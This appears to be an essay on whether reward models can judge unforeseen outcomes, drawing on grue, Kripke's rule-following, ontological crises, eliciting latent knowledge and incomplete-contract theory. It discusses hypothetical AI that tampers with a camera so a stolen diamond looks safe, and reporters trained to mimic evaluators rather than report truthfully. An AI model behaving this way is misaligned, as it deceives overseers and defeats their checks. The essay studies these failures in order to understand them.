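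Each method detects only certain kinds of novelty. Caution responds to unusual numbers inside the reward model, importance weights respond to changes in how likely the policy is to write a text, and rival valuations differ only on features that the network represents. A gene-release plan written in ordinary language could look normal by all of these measures. Even if a system flagged it, evaluators would need to predict the plan's effects on an ecosystem with more than 99% accuracy because the possible damage is so large. On these numbers, refusing would be better, although one plan in five would have been worth carrying out.

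## What a reward model can be said to know about unseen outcomes

A reward model returns a number for any text, including a gene-release plan. It has anything like knowledge only if its numbers for such plans are usually right, and right for a reason that would also hold in similar cases. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it, because it shows the same time all day.

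A reward model can usually be right without meeting that condition. One that scores plans only by how careful they sound does well as long as the careful-sounding plans are also well designed. If someone rewrites the bad plans in careful prose, that model scores them too high, while a model that scores the design still gets them right.

Researchers can run this kind of test in mathematics by changing one step of a solution so that the solution looks just as good but is wrong. Nobody yet knows enough about the outcomes of gene releases to do the same with release plans.

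### Why past judgments don't settle the next one

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if a miner first digs up an emerald after that date, the first hypothesis implies that it will be green and the second that it will be blue.

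Goodman argues that the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" applies to blue things that someone examines before the date and to green things that no one examines before it. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

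Ratings raise the same puzzle. Call a plan "grood" if evaluators have rated it and it is good, or if they haven't and it is bad. In the training data, the good plans are exactly the grood ones, so the ratings can't settle whether a reward model should give high scores to good plans or to grood ones.

Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about rules in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and who works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic then suggests that the answer should have been 5, because the person had always meant "quaddition" by "plus". Quaddition gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 but otherwise gives 5.

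The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the common-sense view that what people meant by a word in the past determines its correct use now and in the future. The skeptic asks which fact about the past determines the correct use. The person's earlier sums don't, because they fit both rules. The person's habits don't either, because they are finite and addition covers infinitely many sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke presents this argument without endorsing it.

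Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's is about whether any fact makes a prediction correct. Suppose that evaluators have compared only plans whose effects end within 57 weeks. Their choices fit the rule "prefer the plan with the greater total benefit", but they also fit a rule that excludes everything after week 57, much as several valuations fitted the plans with two equal features. The two rules give different results for a gene release that affects farms for decades, and the evaluators may never have had either rule in mind.

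### What shared concepts rule out

Nobody seriously expects the next emerald to be blue. Goodman's explanation is that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. The answer Kripke finds in Wittgenstein also relies on what people do. A person counts as meaning addition by "plus" if their answers agree with those of others who use the word.

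A pretrained language model has learned from an enormous record of this shared practice, in which people call plans good and bad for ordinary reasons, and never for being grood. There is also some evidence that a network has useful concepts before anyone trains it on ratings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and work in which researchers found directions in a network's representations that track whether statements are true, without using labels for truth. A linear head could learn to use such a direction from relatively few ratings.

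This reply works against bizarre rules like groodness, but not rules that people might follow. Ignoring effects after 57 weeks is only an extreme form of caring less about the distant future, which many people do. "Sounds careful", "would turn out well" and "evaluators would approve of it" are all ordinary concepts. Pretraining makes all three available to the model but doesn't determine which one the ratings are about.

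Shared practice also doesn't settle cases that a community has never had to judge. People agree well enough on what counts as pest control when a farmer sprays a field. It is unclear whether a gene that spreads by itself into a neighboring country also counts, and more text about spraying wouldn't resolve this. Kripke's example is different because other people can do the sum and compare answers.

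A network may also use concepts that people lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, which researchers would only need to find. But they also thought that the models might do some of their reasoning in alien ways with no short explanation, and that this might become more common as models surpass human abilities.

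### Outcomes that the model's categories can't express

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens to an agent's goal when its ontology changes. Suppose an agent uses classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all. The agent then cannot evaluate a state until someone translates the goal into the terms of the new model.

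De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over the old ones and then use the old values:

value of new state = Σ P(old state | new state) × value of old state.

The probabilities come from the structure of the two models. A good translation lets either model simulate the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. The two models should also predict similar observations. A program searches for the translations in both directions that come closest to meeting these conditions, measuring the mismatch with KL divergence.

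In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program.

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
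| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right-hand end gets a value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

A more basic limit is that the translation uses only the agent's movements and what it sees. If old positions 2 and 3 had been worth 0 and 10, the new middle position would be worth about 5. That is a reasonable guess if the position is just another stretch of corridor, but the value would still be about 5 if it contained something harmful that affected neither the agent's movements nor what it saw.

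When the goal of de Blanc's agent becomes undefined, the agent can't make plans until someone resolves the problem. A reward model still returns a score, which is in some ways worse. If its network has no category for a gene that spreads by itself, it may represent the release as something like a long-lasting pesticide and score it accordingly, much as the robot's classifier labeled some lava as a target. De Blanc's paper ends by leaving open a version of the problem that is very close to reward modeling, in which a programmer gives values for only some states and wants the agent to generalize to the rest.

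### Outcomes that look better than they are

De Blanc also considers defining an agent's goal in terms of what it observes, since its possible observations stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about the world, and the agent might manipulate its observations instead.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this problem with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI controls so much equipment that people can't follow its more complicated plans, so they watch a model's prediction of what the vault's camera would show after each plan, and they rate the result. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the AI searches for plans with high scores. One plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it in place.

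People would rate that video highly, so a reward model that copied their ratings perfectly would too. Its score would correctly predict their rating but be wrong about the diamond. More ratings of the same kind, an ensemble or better calibration wouldn't help, because these methods bring the score closer to what evaluators would say.

A gene release could go wrong in the same way. Suppose evaluators judge a release by the number of insects caught in traps, and the altered gene makes insects avoid traps. The count would fall and the evaluators would approve the release, even though the crops were no safer. Waiting twenty years before rating the release would help only if someone also checked the crops for damage.

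The prediction model in the vault example has information that the evaluators lack, because it has to take the tampering into account to predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

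They describe two reporters that training could produce. A direct translator converts what the prediction model has computed into human terms. If the model tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator checks whether the diamond's location is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so they fit the training data equally well.

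If evaluators make even a few predictable mistakes, training favors the human simulator over the direct translator, even though the direct translator's answers are correct. Suppose that evaluators are wrong about 10 of 1,000 cases, always for the same reason, and that each reporter gives its answers with 99% confidence. The human simulator matches every label, so its average loss is 0.01. The direct translator contradicts the 10 wrong labels, with a loss of 4.6 on each, so its average loss is 0.056.

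Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on the training measure under every change to its environment. If evaluators make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluators instead of being honest. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere, training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluators.

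Their result about perfect evaluators shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed. Training could still favor honest agents for other reasons, such as simplicity. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would most naturally answer by translating the prediction model, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. A penalty on complexity might not be enough, because a prediction model can be so large and strange that translating it takes more work than simulating a person.

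Christiano and colleagues also consider better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC, the research center where Christiano and colleagues worked, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to de Blanc's problem.

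*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, labels each judgment with its evaluator's quality, and then prompts the model for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. This could work if extending the trend from poor to good evaluators leads to the truth. But nobody has judgments from an ideal evaluator to train on, so the model has to extrapolate again, this time from real evaluators to an ideal one.

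Developers want the reporter to be a translator, but they train an ordinary reward model to predict what evaluators will choose. If that training succeeds completely, the reward model will be a human simulator.

### Whether people have to describe states in advance

The case for learning from ratings is that people can recognize a good outcome without having described it beforehand. Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, where two firms may agree to trade a product that neither can describe yet because one of them still has to invent it. The irrelevance theorem in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) gives conditions under which the firms do as well as if they could describe the product in advance.

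The theorem requires the parties to foresee their possible payoffs and the probability of each, even though they can't foresee the physical details. Suppose they know that they will have three options, worth different amounts to each of them. They can number the options and agree now to carry out number 1 at a price of 7, without knowing what number 1 will be. Once the product exists, they list the physical action that each number stands for, which Maskin and Tirole call the deciphering key.

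The parties themselves therefore supply the missing details after the uncertainty has resolved. In Maskin and Tirole's simplest example, a seller will deliver one unit of a product, which is worth a known amount v if it is the right product and nothing otherwise. Nobody can say beforehand what the right product will be. The contract lets the seller describe a product later, and the buyer then either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing. The buyer has no reason to pay for the wrong product, so the seller has to offer the right one to get paid.

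In more complicated cases, the parties need a reason to report their payoffs truthfully. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a procedure in which the buyer announces what the product is worth and the seller announces what it costs to make. The price rises with both numbers, so the buyer has an incentive to understate the value.

Suppose the product is worth 10 to the buyer, who announces 6. The seller can challenge this by offering a choice between buying at 8 and not trading. If the value were 6, the buyer would lose 2 by buying and would refuse. At the true value of 10, the buyer gains 2 by accepting, which exposes the lie. The buyer pays a fine when the seller challenges, but if the challenge fails, the seller pays twice as much. With large enough fines, both parties do best by telling the truth.

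The theorem has several other conditions. Both parties have to know the true state once it occurs, and a court has to be able to check which actions are possible. The parties must also be unable to renegotiate, because otherwise they could agree to cancel the fines that keep them honest. (Maskin shows that random fines can solve this problem if both parties dislike risk.)

The contract also can't depend on details that have no effect on what the parties want. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose widgets come out blue after hard work and red after slacking. If the parties could foresee the colors, the contract could pay for blue widgets and protect the worker from bad luck with quality. If they can't foresee them, pay has to depend on quality, and a hard worker can lose money by chance. Neither party cares about the color, so nothing they later report about their payoffs can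 reveal it.

### Frozen models and fresh ratings

The theorem gives no reason to think that a frozen reward model can supply the deciphering key for an outcome nobody has seen. Training a reward model resembles what the theorem requires in that evaluators report how good outcomes are without describing every possible state. But if the developer then freezes the model, all of those reports come before the new state occurs. New ratings of what actually happened are closer to what the theorem requires.

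| Condition in the theorem | Frozen reward model | New human rating |
|---|---|---|
| The parties report their payoffs after the state occurs | Evaluators gave their ratings beforehand | A person can rate the outcome after it occurs |
| Both parties know the true state | The model receives a text or an image | The person may see only the same text or image |
| One party can challenge the other's report | Nobody challenges the score | Other evaluators can disagree |
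| The parties choose an action once they know its value | The score guides the choice before anyone knows the value | The rating guides the choice only if the outcome comes first |

The last condition is the hardest for gene releases to meet. In the theorem, the parties learn what each option is worth after the state occurs and before they choose. People have to decide on a gene release before they learn its value. An evaluator who reads a new plan tomorrow will be rating a text rather than an outcome. Unlike the buyer in the simplest example, who can return the wrong product, people can't recall a gene once it has spread through a wild population.

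Maskin acknowledges relying "exceedingly heavily" on the ability to foresee payoffs and says that this may be too much to expect of real people. Evaluators would have to know, for example, that a release has a 5% chance of an outcome worth −1,000 without knowing what that outcome would be. Comparisons of slug plans don't provide such probabilities.

The theorem is about people who might lie to each other for gain. Reward models usually fail because they lack information, and a fine can't make up for that. The theorem still shows that having no advance description of an outcome is harmless in principle if informed people can report its value in time.

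Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument that nobody can describe every situation doesn't contradict this. They claim that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They cite Maskin and Tirole only on the difficulty of describing or verifying some contingencies, and don't discuss the irrelevance theorem. They mention learning rewards from human feedback only in passing, as one response to the limits on what designers can specify. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether ratings can replace a description of states.

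Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a community's norms would have to fill the gaps. The mover in their example usually walks around the vase, but if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, breaking it might be fine, though perhaps not if the patients believed the vase was sacred. They think that listing a community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and they want AI systems to learn to predict what the community would condemn. They distinguish this from learning preferences, because norms belong to a group and one person's choices may not reveal them.

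The strongest argument for relying on ratings is that pretraining already provides some ability to judge kinds of outcomes that no one has rated. A language model's training text covers vases, medical emergencies and sacred objects, so evaluators don't need to rate every combination. If people also keep rating real results, they can correct the model when it misjudges a new one. This suits stories and soup recipes, because a reader can see the whole story, a cook can taste the soup within an hour, and a bad result does little harm. People therefore don't need to describe good stories in advance.

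The strongest argument against ratings is that they work only if someone who understands the outcome can judge it in time to change the decision. It is also hard to predict what a community would condemn when it has not yet faced the question. This argument is much stronger for the gene release, because ratings of familiar plans don't show how people would value a permanent change to a wild species. Even a model that reproduces those ratings perfectly can still be wrong about whatever the evaluators overlooked.

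Developers could bring a gene release closer to the theorem's conditions by doing it in stages. They might start with insects in a sealed greenhouse, then have people inspect the insects and crops and give new ratings before going further. Judgments of real results would replace some guesses while people could still stop the release. But a greenhouse contains no wild population, so the effects that matter most might not appear until after the final stage.
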